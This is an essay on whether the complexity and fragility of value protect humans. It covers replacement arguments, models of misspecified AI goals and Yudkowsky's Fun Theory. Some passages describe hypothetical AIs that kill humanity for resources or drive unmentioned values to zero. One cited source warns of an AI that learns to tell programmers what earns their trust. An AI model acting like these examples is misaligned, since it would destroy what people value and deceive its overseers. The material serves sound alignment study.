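# Does the complexity-of-value view protect humans, or only humanlike values?

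## What does it mean to ask whether a theory of value protects humans?

Complexity of value is the thesis that no single principle, such as maximising happiness, captures what humans value, and no short computer program could specify what they value. It comes from writers on artificial intelligence who asked what goals to give a machine far more capable than its makers. Its best-known advocate, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds a second thesis, the fragility of value, which holds that an optimised future may lose nearly all its worth if even one component of human values is missing or altered.

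It is unclear whether the two theses together defend humans, even though they sound like a defence of humanity. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky claims that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals) "will contain almost nothing of worth". He then imagines a galactic civilisation of beings who look nothing like him, whose pleasures he cannot begin to share, and who form alliances for incomprehensible ends. He counts this as a good outcome, writing "That's what the Future looks like if things go right", though a newcomer would take it for the disaster.

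The statements do not contradict each other. On his account, a set of values has to pass down the generations, and bodies and ways of life may change as far as those values allow. But his picture of success neither includes nor requires human beings. Someone who read the opening claim as a reason to keep people around may have read too much into it.

The same uncertainty appears outside philosophy. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes a Business Insider report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander at first thought the two camps could not be reconciled, but then found he could imagine futures that would put him on either side, depending on what the digital life was like.

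### Some terms

A standard of value determines which outcomes are better than others. The simplest proposed standard is hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines its ethical form as the view that only pleasure has value and only displeasure has disvalue.

Under a given standard, some things have final value and others only instrumental value. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, takes this distinction from her colleague Johann Frick. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, whatever use it may also have. Medicine has instrumental value. Friendship could have either kind of value, depending on the standard. A hedonist values it for the pleasure it brings and would give it up for a drug that brought more, while someone who counts friendship among the final goods would not. Human beings, likewise, may have final value, or they may only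 be where valuable things happen at present.

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Most people would count a dog as a moral patient, but not a hammer. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that machines with conscious experience, desires and the capacity to reason could be moral patients too. An upload, a person whose mind has been copied or transferred from a brain to a computer, could also be one. Posthumans are beings whom technology has altered so much that "human" no longer describes them well. Transhumanists favour such alterations, and the philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, lists immortality, superintelligence and new senses such as echolocation among their hopes.

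Other possible minds have goals that almost nobody would call worthwhile. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that always takes the action that leads to the most paperclips. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, relies on the "orthogonality thesis", which says that an agent at any level of intelligence can have goals of this kind, so making the AI more intelligent would not give it better ones. In Alexander's version, the machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips without being conscious, making art or caring about philosophy. The example is a reply to people who say that the future should go its own way, most of whom are picturing an interesting alien society and have not considered that the future might contain nobody.

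Hedonium, matter arranged to yield as much simple pleasure as possible per unit of resources, is a harder case. The EA Forum's entry *Hedonium* credits the word to a 2012 essay by Shulman. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might make it. The AI would run digital minds in states of euphoria and, to save resources, strip out every faculty that pleasure does not need, which might include memory, sensory perception and language. It might also share most of the underlying machinery among many minds. The resulting minds would be blissful but would not know where they were or what they were happy about. A hedonist has to call a universe full of hedonium a triumph, but by most other standards it looks more like a galaxy full of paperclips, except that it would contain pleasure.

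### Four things a theory might protect

Here, a theory of value protects a thing if it gives a reason to keep that thing even when a good substitute is available. "Humanity" is a poor name for the thing because writers use the word so differently. Torres points out that Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. By that definition, an AI built on Earth would count as humanity, so humanity would survive even if the AI killed every human. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and also for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Torres observes that two people who both say human extinction must not happen may agree on very little.

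It helps to separate four candidates:

- the people now alive, as individuals;
- the species *Homo sapiens*;
- lines of descent from humans, meaning children and their children however much altered, along with uploads and whatever the uploads become;
- humanlike values, such as love, curiosity and a dislike of endless repetition, in any body whatever.

In ordinary life these go together, which is why nobody needs four words for them. Each could survive alone, however.

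Torres describes a case in which a superintelligent AI persuades everyone, by argument, that having children is wrong. Nobody dies early, and the species dies out over about 120 years. If we add that the AI then switches itself off, everyone now alive still gets a full life, but everything else on the list ends when they die.

Finneron-Burns separates the species from the traits people value with a thought experiment she calls the Stupid Virus. An infection removes people's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. The survivors are still *Homo sapiens*, but they have lost most of what anyone prized about humans. Removing descent as well takes a more fanciful example, since every human so far has had human parents. In this example, everyone dies, and centuries later a machine assembles human embryos from a genetic database and gives them the virus. The resulting beings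 would have, more or less, only their species in common with earlier humans.

Suppose that parents redesign their children slightly in each generation for a million years. The result is a different species that spends its time copying itself and cares about nothing. The chain of parents and children is unbroken, but everyone alive today is long dead, and the human form and human values have disappeared.

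In a variant of Alexander's optimistic story, humanlike values survive without humans. AIs with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, make art, argue over philosophy and remember their makers fondly, while humans die out on Earth. Alexander's version includes some cyborgs, part human and part machine. Without them, no human individual, species or lineage survives, though much of what humans care about does.

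Several existing distinctions address parts of this question. In a 2023 Salon article, Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction: terminal, in which the species ends; final, in which it ends and leaves no successors; and normative, in which there are successors but they lack some attribute that matters. All three terms concern what exists afterwards, so they don't cover what happens to people alive at the time. Torres's 2025 paper includes those people by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process with its suffering and early deaths, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. A person can object to one and be indifferent to the other. With some qualifications, Torres thinks extinction is bad only because of what the process does to those who undergo it.

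The choice among the four affects whether protecting humanity requires protecting humans. Finneron-Burns considers defining humanity by what humans can do and achieve, and by their flourishing, and she accepts that humanity could then continue without any humans. Admiring humanity for its music and science is therefore not in itself a reason to protect the people who produce them.

### The replacement argument

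The classic threat to humans from within moral philosophy is the replacement argument, which began as an objection to total utilitarianism. That theory holds that an act is right if and only if it leads to at least as great a sum of well-being as any other available act. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who wrote in 1984 that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if they are replaced by equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived. Knutsson also restates a version he calls Suboptimal Earth, which he credits to Jamieson and the philosopher David Pearce. In this version, the replacements may be genetically modified biological beings, brains in vats or sentient machines, and the future sum of well-being becomes greater, though possibly only slightly. Total utilitarianism then implies that killing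 and replacing everyone would be right.

In its simple hedonistic form the argument has three premises.

1. Only total welfare matters, and welfare is pleasure minus displeasure.
2. Beings of some other kind could produce more welfare than humans do from each unit of resources.
3. Resources are limited, so whatever sustains humans is unavailable to those other beings.

Therefore replacing humans with them would be an improvement.

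A little algebra shows how much the second premise does. Let R be the available resources, h the welfare that a unit of resources yields when humans use it, and d the welfare it yields when the other beings do. If humans receive x units, total welfare is

W = hx + d(R − x) = dR − (d − h)x.

Whenever d is greater than h, each unit that goes to humans lowers the total, so the total is highest when x is zero. Replacing humans would also cause fear, grief and perhaps pain, which lower the total by an amount K. Replacement is still an improvement if (d − h)x exceeds K, where x is now everything that humans would otherwise have used. K is lost only once, while x grows with the length of the future, so over a long enough future even a small advantage in efficiency outweighs K.

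Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to expect d to be greater than h. Software can be copied quickly. Digital minds with humanlike abilities might think thousands of times faster than people and so fit more experience into a year. Human pleasures fade through boredom and tolerance, and evolution may have made human pains stronger than human pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring and no single meal can gain it as much. Engineered minds need not inherit any of these traits. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would give 120 times as many months of life. The figure is hypothetical, and the whole case rests on their assumption that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. If no machine can feel anything, d is zero for machines and the argument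 needs beneficiaries other than machines.

Shulman and Bostrom write that where such minds already exist, a "simple utilitarian" view implies that people should hand over all resources to them and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful, which treats humanity's survival as only instrumentally valuable. They do not recommend doing so, and they point out that leaving humans 0.01% of resources would reduce the value attainable on a total utilitarian view by only about 0.01%. That is reassuring in practice, but the theory still counts the humans' share as a loss.

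The argument doesn't depend on killing, either. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) proposes that humanity should engineer its own extinction over generations by having artificial children instead of natural ones, and it rules out both force and suicide. The plan would end the species while sparing everyone now alive, so a prohibition on murder doesn't apply to it.

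Anyone who wants to resist will probably start with the first premise, which the complexity of value directly challenges. The Arbital entry reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, achievement and adventure. A little more freedom may make a person a little happier, but a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would find more direct methods. The entry's example is a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. Some people are content with that outcome. Others, as the LessWrong forum's entry on hedonium notes, treat the unattractiveness of hedonium as evidence that values do not all reduce to happiness. If they are right, human lives contain goods that hedonium lacks, and replacing human lives with hedonium could be a catastrophic loss. So far, the complexity thesis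 seems to protect humans.

The first premise, however, combines the claim that welfare consists of pleasure with the claim that only total welfare matters, regardless of who has it. Complexity of value contradicts the first claim but, by itself, is compatible with the second. Knutsson briefly notes this difficulty for a pluralist theory that counts beauty as well as well-being and also includes a requirement to be courageous. A critic could object that the theory approves of eliminating the world whenever a happier and more beautiful one would replace it, provided that the act was consistent with a courageous character. Adding more goods changes which replacements count as improvements, but Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could surpass humans in knowledge, friendship and achievement as well as in pleasure.

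Many people, including Alexander, would object even to a replacement of that quality. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and they are more advanced than humans, but he would still fight them. He appeals to the right to life, liberty and property, which does not depend on how many goods a theory of value lists. That right also covers only some of what one might want to protect, since he says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to impose it by force.

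A theory on which discovery, friendship and novelty have value alongside pleasure gives a clear reason to prefer humans to hedonium. It is an open question whether the theory gives any reason to prefer humans to other beings who discover things and make friends at least as well as humans do, and who also tire of repetition.

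## Why do some AI theorists hold that value is complex and fragile?

### What the two theses claim

Defenders of the thesis that human value is complex state it in terms of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that fully describes it. A string of a million ones has low Kolmogorov complexity, since one line of code will print it. For the results of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the results themselves. According to the thesis, human values are closer to the coin tosses than to the string of ones. In practice, according to Arbital, this means that nobody can write a short statement of goals that an AI could pursue with acceptable results without looking at humans again.

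Frankena's list of goods is the usual evidence, but the detail inside each item matters more than the length of the list. In an example from Arbital, somebody tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests a universe filled with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. When the person objects that friends should be real, the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each of the person's answers adds information that did not follow from the earlier ones, so the specification keeps getting longer.

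Another, more general reason to expect attempts at reduction to fail is that long strings vastly outnumber short programs, so most strings have no shorter description. Arbital notes that fewer than one in 1,024 of all 1,000-byte strings has a description of 990 bytes. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the figure concerns strings picked at random, and human values were not. The motions of the planets also once seemed complicated, but a few equations turned out to describe them. Arbital concedes that it has no general proof, but it contrasts ethics with the search for truth. Truth-seeking has a simple core, preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, so brains that evolved to find fruit could later work out general relativity. Ethics seems to have no comparable core from which the rest would follow.

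Taken strictly, the definition in terms of program length is too strong, because a very short program might pick out human values by simulating evolution repeatedly and keeping a species that resembled humanity. Arbital therefore restricts the thesis to methods that someone could acceptably use, which excludes this one because it would need absurd computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. Arbital also exempts "meta" solutions, which tell an AI how to find out what people value instead of telling it what is valuable. One example is Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would do what humans would want if they knew more and thought faster. That instruction is short only because the AI would get the missing information from the humans it refers to.

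Fragility concerns what happens when a description of human values is slightly wrong. A LessWrong wiki page compares values to a telephone number, since a caller who gets nine of ten digits right does not reach someone who is 90% like the friend they wanted. In Arbital's version, an AI that has 950 of the 1,000 bytes that define a good life may produce none of the value instead of 95% of it, for instance because the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious. Yudkowsky makes a more cautious claim in his 2009 essay on Read the Sequences. He writes that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", and claims only that more than one possible blow would.

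Neither complexity nor fragility entails the other, although Arbital treats fragility as one of three propositions that together imply complexity. Suppose the good consisted of a thousand unrelated things, each worth a thousandth of the total. A full description would be long, but an AI that omitted one item could still deliver 99.9% of the value, so value would be complex without being fragile. Under hedonism, value would be simple but fragile. The theory fits into a sentence, but an AI whose version left out the requirement that someone feel the pleasure might fill the universe with reward signals that nobody experiences, which a hedonist would consider worthless. Showing that value has many components is therefore not enough to show that small mistakes could ruin the future.

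Yudkowsky made this case to an academic audience in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a short conference paper. Friendly AI was the name for the problem of ensuring that a self-improving and eventually superintelligent system turns out well. He observed that newcomers tended either to propose a simple design as a solution or to object that people should not constrain their creations. He replied that the problem can be solved, but not simply, and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as a basis for further reflection. The values that result from this process could differ from those humans hold now.

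### The argument of 2009

Yudkowsky says in the Read the Sequences essay that a full defence would draw on about three-quarters of what he had written on the blog Overcoming Bias. The essay contains enough of the argument to reconstruct it:

1. Human values came from evolution, which could have produced different ones.
2. Intelligence does not bring those values with it, so a mind built without them will not acquire them by thinking.
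3. A powerful optimiser whose standard leaves out some component of value will drive that component towards nothing.
4. For more than one component, a future without it is nearly worthless, however much the future has of everything else.
5. Once such an optimiser controls the future, nothing remains that would want to restore the missing component.

Boredom illustrates the claims about evolution and intelligence. An animal that always returns to the same berry bush may miss a better one, so some taste for variety helps it survive. AI researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A well-designed machine would try alternatives for as long as the expected gain justified the time and resources, then settle on the best. Humans evolved a cruder mechanism, a desire for novelty for its own sake, which persists even when searching for something better is no longer worthwhile.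 Yudkowsky concludes that the vast majority of possible optimisers would explore efficiently and then keep repeating the best thing they had found.

A machine judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has, so a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to adopt a goal that would lead to fewer of them. This is a reply to the many people who expect a superintelligence to notice that such a goal is stupid and change it. Anyone who thinks that every mind that understands moral truths is motivated by them will reject this reply. In the essay, Yudkowsky relies on his earlier posts rather than trying to persuade them.

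*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the claim about omitted components within a simplified model. The model describes the world by a list of attributes, and a human wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. A robot receives a goal that mentions only some of the attributes. If the robot's efforts settle on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its lowest possible level there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that its goal mentions, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

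This is weaker than Yudkowsky's argument requires, because a component of value can disappear without much other value being lost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of an online platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. If the goal includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the robot ends up with about 7.07 of each and no diversity or well-being. The total is then 14.1, or 71% of the best.

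If utility were the product of the four attributes instead, the best state would score 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 and the robot's state would score zero. The robot reduces the omitted attributes to zero in both versions, but this destroys all the value only in the second. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do prove, under further conditions, that the robot will make things arbitrarily bad if an omitted attribute can itself become bad enough, as community well-being might by turning into misery. If an omitted good can only disappear, Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on his fourth premise, that its absence spoils the rest.

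### Three omissions

He supports that premise with three imaginary minds, each of which has nearly the whole of human value.

The mind without boredom finds one superb experience and replays it forever, across as much of the universe as it can reach. Another mind wants the feelings that humans most enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The last mind values everything except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but it is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

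The unconscious discoverer is the strongest of the cases, if it is possible, because almost everyone, hedonists included, would agree that a universe without consciousness has lost whatever made it good. The case of boredom is much easier to dispute. The replayed experience is assumed to be superb, and the mind never finds it stale, so a hedonist would value the millionth repetition as highly as the first. A reader who thinks that repetitions add nothing would still count one superb experience, which is almost nothing compared with what the galaxies could have held, but more than a universe of paperclips contains. The deluded mind falls between these two cases. Most people want real friends, but some would say that a lifetime of imagined friendship has a fair amount of value.

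A conscious mind with a taste for novelty and real friends could supply all the missing components without being human or ever having met a human. The cases therefore count against hedonium and unconscious machines, but not against replacing humans with conscious, curious and sociable minds. That would take a case in which the future is nearly worthless only because concern for existing humans is missing. Yudkowsky gives no such case in the essay, and it would be hard to reconcile with his cheerful picture of a galaxy full of incomprehensible strangers.

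### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, offer a model of how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. They suppose that the value of a future is a product of N factors:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

Each factor is a score between 0 and 1 for something like happiness, autonomy or diversity. A footnote in *No Easy Eutopia* lists six scores for an imaginary future: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. If the score of 0.03 were 0.90, the average would be 0.93 and the product 0.64. The one low score therefore lowers the value of the future by about a sixth if we average the scores, and by 97% if we multiply them.

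To see how common such failures might be, Moorhouse and MacAskill let each score fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. With N factors, the average value of a future is then (1/2)^N, or about 0.03 for five factors. In the five-factor case, a future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48. On these assumptions, only about 1.5% of futures reach half that value.

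The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If no factor could fall below one half, the average for five factors would be 0.75⁵, or 0.24, which is more than seven times as high. The scores may also not be independent, since a society wise enough to get autonomy right would probably do better than average on diversity. Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison with individual lives supports only a moderate version of the model. They suggest that a life that goes well in every way except for chronic pain may be much closer in value to a typical life than to the best ones. Such a life would lose a lot of value but still be worth a good deal, as a typical life is.

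They then ask which moral views make the best futures a narrow target. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and they call a future "mostly great" if it scores more than 0.5. A view is "fussy" if a mostly great future is very unlikely unless people deliberately aim for the best outcome, and "easygoing" if a wide range of futures would count as mostly great.

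Total utilitarianism is fussy because it makes value proportional to the resources that people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Putting an upper limit on how much value humanity can add makes a mostly great future easier to reach, but not necessarily by much. If a view totals good and bad things separately and limits each total, devoting one part in 10²² of all resources to bad things can stop a future from being mostly great. Views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit are more easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill find them hard to believe, partly because they imply that a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

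Their conclusion that most plausible views are fussy is milder than Yudkowsky's thesis. He predicts a future worth so little that nobody would mourn its loss, whereas a future that scores far below 0.5 can still be wonderful in absolute terms. On the total utilitarian view, a solar system of a hundred billion free and happy people would be such a future.

Their definition of extinction also matters to anyone who hopes that fragility will protect humans. They define it as the human population falling to zero with no "morally valuable successor" replacing it. If a valuable successor takes over, extinction in their sense has not happened, and they allow that a society run by AI systems might reach a near-best future. So even if only an extremely narrow range of futures is near-best, that range could include no humans.

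### Complex values and complex things

In 2023 the AI theorist Nate Soares wrote a parable against taking comfort in the thought that a superintelligence would have complicated goals of its own. Readers can easily take that comfort if they hear "complexity of value" as praise of complexity. Soares and Yudkowsky reprint the parable in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

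In the parable, an engineer doubts that an AI's values will be simple, and he is glad because he values complexity. The AI becomes superintelligent and burns humanity and the biosphere for fuel. It pulls apart stars, including those of young alien civilisations, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures perform exaggerated dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. Nobody watches, since the AI never had feelings and has already had itself dismantled. The shows are complex in the technical sense, because no two of the puppets' utterances are alike.

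The AI in this story has complex values and makes complex things, but it lacks the particular values that would make those things worth having. Complexity alone does not give something value, since a page of random letters is more complex by Kolmogorov's measure than a page of Tolstoy.

Complex values also need not lead to a complex future. The LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that agents who inherited all of human value might still create something simple. Suppose, for example, that there are a thousand final goods and the value of a future is the sum of the amounts of each. A unit of resources produces one unit of any good except one simple pleasure, of which it produces 1.01 units. An agent who cares about all thousand goods and wants the largest total will put all its resources into the simple pleasure.

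Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar result for any view on which value is proportional to resources. The best future then consists of copies of whatever arrangement yields the most value per unit of resources, which they say might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. So a long list of goods rules out hedonium only if the value of each good depends on the others, as in the product model, or if each good adds less value the more of it there already is.

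On the If Anyone Builds It page, Soares and Yudkowsky say that they care about minds of every kind, including those with values nothing like their own, and that they expect a hastily built superintelligence to leave the galaxies empty of such minds. They also consider the killing of everyone now alive a tragedy in itself. That objection gives humans some protection, but it doesn't depend on value being fragile, because it would apply equally if the AI went on to build something magnificent.

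### Do language models refute the argument?

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can now do something no computer could in 2009: generate a fluent explanation of what would be wrong with a universe that replayed the same blissful experience over and over. If machines have learned human values from text, perhaps those values were never that hard to specify.

In 2001 the AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers should then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* recounts his objection that such an AI might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. It also recounts that Hibbard replied indignantly that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also make it recognise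 human expressions. But a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a smiling person without having goals that favour the person.

Yudkowsky's side makes the same reply about language models, that understanding what people value is different from caring about it. The LessWrong wiki page linked to Arbital's illustrates this with the paperclip maximizer, which could understand morality perfectly and still care only about paperclips. Similarly, a good con artist understands his victims' hopes very well without caring about them.

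The objection does not refute the complexity thesis. A language model is a huge program trained on a vast amount of human writing, so its success does not show that a short program could specify human values. Yudkowsky had already recommended in 2011 that AIs learn those values in detail. Language models do weaken a worry raised on Arbital that training data might never contain the distinctions needed to specify them.

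It is harder to say whether good answers are evidence of good motives. Arbital recommends being suspicious of any AI that seems to produce correct moral answers "from nowhere", because it has more probably learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. Language models have read a great deal of human writing about right and wrong, so their answers do not come from nowhere and the advice does not clearly apply to them. If we applied it to every AI that answered well, no answer could count as evidence of good motives.

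More recent work examines how closely an AI's goals would have to match human values. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine a training process that guarantees a close match between the AI's actual goals and human values over nearly all possible states of the world. Suppose that the states form a continuum, and that an AI passes only if there is less than a one-in-a-billion chance that it disagrees with humans by more than a billionth about the value of a randomly chosen state. Some set of goals would still pass this test and lead to the worst possible state. One example is the human valuation with a very thin spike of extra value added at the worst state. Random testing will almost certainly miss the spike, but a strong enough optimiser will end up in that state.

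The theorem shows that such goals exist but, as Cross and colleagues stress, gives no probability that training would produce them. They describe the spiked valuation as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict enough test to be well aligned with humanity. Good behaviour in language models is therefore some evidence of good goals, but its strength depends on which goals training tends to produce, a question that neither the complexity nor the fragility of value settles.

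### Does fragility require extreme optimisation?

Cross and colleagues define a catastrophic goal by what happens as the power of the AI pursuing it grows without limit. To show how much depends on that power, they describe an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Humans assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two outcomes in which one train turns, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The AI assigns the same values, except that it gives the crash 1.0.

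In one kind of optimisation they describe, the AI multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by e^(kg) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Here g is the value that the AI assigns to the outcome, and k measures its power. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the formula gives these results:

| Optimising power (k) | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
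| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

An optimiser with the wrong goal does little harm while it is weak, but almost certainly causes a crash in utility once it is strong. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's platform example, pursuing the incomplete goal raises total utility at first, but utility then levels off and falls.

A powerful enough AI can do damage even if its goal leaves nothing out. Neth, a critic of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, pointed out that they had considered only goals with missing attributes. Cross and colleagues therefore study an AI that wants more of everything humans want but trades one thing against another at a different rate. A restaurant's AI might care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, as the owners do, and still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. How much harm this does depends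 on which combinations are physically possible. The AI will at least end in a state where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. That state would be the worst possible one only if the range of possibilities had an unusual shape.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument assumes extreme optimisation, since the minds he describes remake everything within reach. People with lopsided values run companies and countries, but they rarely destroy everything they don't value, partly because other people resist them. Someone who thinks no AI will ever have much more power than these people can accept the fragility thesis without accepting Yudkowsky's conclusion about the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill's model has no optimiser, and futures score badly in it because several things have to go right at once. But the model supports only the claim that most futures fall far short of the best.

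Those who do expect such power have reason to limit it. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the quantilizer, an AI that picks from, say, the best tenth of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human who can keep revising the robot's goal may gain from its work even when each version of the goal is incomplete. That arrangement needs humans to notice what the current goal leaves out, but an AI could take corrections from people without counting their lives among the things it should promote.

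## What do the writings on fun and eudaimonia want the future to contain?

People can correct an AI's goals only if they have some idea of what they want the future to contain. Yudkowsky tried to describe such a future in Fun Theory, a series of blog posts written mostly in December 2008 and January 2009. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* calls the series "a concrete theory of transhuman values" and part of the complexity of value thesis. Among other questions, Yudkowsky asks how much fun the universe holds and whether we will ever run out.

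LessWrong's *fun theory* entry says one worry behind the series was that greatly enhanced minds might run out of challenges and then face endless boredom. Yudkowsky told a reader that he wanted to keep people who turn away from transhumanism because they cannot imagine any future in which they would be happy. He also wanted to argue against religion on the grounds that nobody has arranged the present world for eudaimonia. Eudaimonia is the ancient Greek word for a life that flourishes as a whole, which takes more than feeling good.

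In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky condensed the series into advice for authors who want to invent a world where people might like to live, so some of the laws are partly about storytelling. For instance, he thinks a real society might abolish all pain or just the worst of it, but a story has to keep some. Several passages mention humans as the audience.

### The pill that replaces discovery

Yudkowsky had already argued against reducing value to happiness in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). He recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him he would not take them. Stock answered that real science couldn't compete because the pills would be so much more fun, and Yudkowsky said he would then make sure never to take one.

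Stock seemed to assume that people want discoveries for the happiness they bring. Yudkowsky replies that happiness is a consequence of many things people do, and may often be the most important one, but for this view to be right, it must be the only consequence that matters in any decision. If he takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post, he may value the relief both for its own sake and because it helps him write. Similarly, a scientist can want both the joy and the discovery.

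He claims that full value needs both an objective and a subjective part. A screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room, where nobody ever sees them, has no value for him as an end. The pill supplies the enjoyment without the discovery. He also cares how people reach a state, and would think less of the outcome if a hidden puppet master had steered them there, even if they never found out.

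Hedonium fails this test because its minds' enjoyment isn't about anything. Those minds could still have some value, since Yudkowsky says only that both parts are necessary for *full* value. The test doesn't mention the human species. He says everything he values involves "people and their experiences" at some point, and an alien chemist who made a real discovery and loved it would supply both parts.

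The argument will not persuade someone who would happily take the pill. Commenting on a later post in the series, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was stating his intuitions without arguing for them, and asked what the point was of hearing his "wish lists". Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what an argument about final values could be, beyond sharing the mental images that bring out a person's preferences. The pill is one of these images, and it shows many readers that they care about more than happiness, but it can't prove a committed hedonist wrong.

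### Novelty, challenge and growth

In the first of the 31 laws, Yudkowsky recommends picturing an ordinary day for someone who has lived in the utopia for some time. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that he will never have to work again, but after two months he may find that life much less fun. The idea comes from the opening essay, *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*. *High Challenge* adds that making a video game easier does not always improve it, and that the same is true of a life. A better world would remove the drudgery and leave people with harder and more interesting things to do.

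*Complex Novelty* requires experiences that are new to people and preferably teach them something. Superficial variety doesn't count. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky says that playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever would be boring even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. But he doesn't want people to get bored of everything they repeat. Breathing is too basic to vary, and thinking is so general that it allows for endless different thoughts. He wants people to look for novelty between those two levels.

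Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a conscious chess program. Every game seems new to it until it gains the ability to watch its own code run and sees the same routine evaluating positions over and over. He suggests that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt such routines from boredom. "Singularity Fun Theory" proposes the same remedy for "autopotent" minds, which have full access to their own workings and the power to change them. Both discussions are about boredom in minds quite unlike a human brain.

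A mind that generalises quickly uses up novelty sooner, because it sees the pattern after a few examples and learns nothing from further ones. But greater intelligence also gives the mind new problems that it could not understand before. Yudkowsky therefore wants people to become smarter over time, fast enough to make sense of their old experiences but slowly enough to get used to their new abilities.

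His example of an unlimited supply of insights is the Busy Beaver problem from computer science. Turing machines are very simple theoretical computers, and the problem is to find the most steps that one with n internal states can run on a blank tape before it stops. The maximum for one to five states is 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No single method gives the answer for every n, so someone who kept solving larger cases would keep needing new ideas.

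This requirement does not support keeping humans as they are. A person whose intelligence never grew would run short of things to learn in a long enough life. Under Fun Theory, that person should then change, and after enough changes "human" may no longer be the right word. *Continuous Improvement* has a similar implication, since it says each individual's life should keep getting better.

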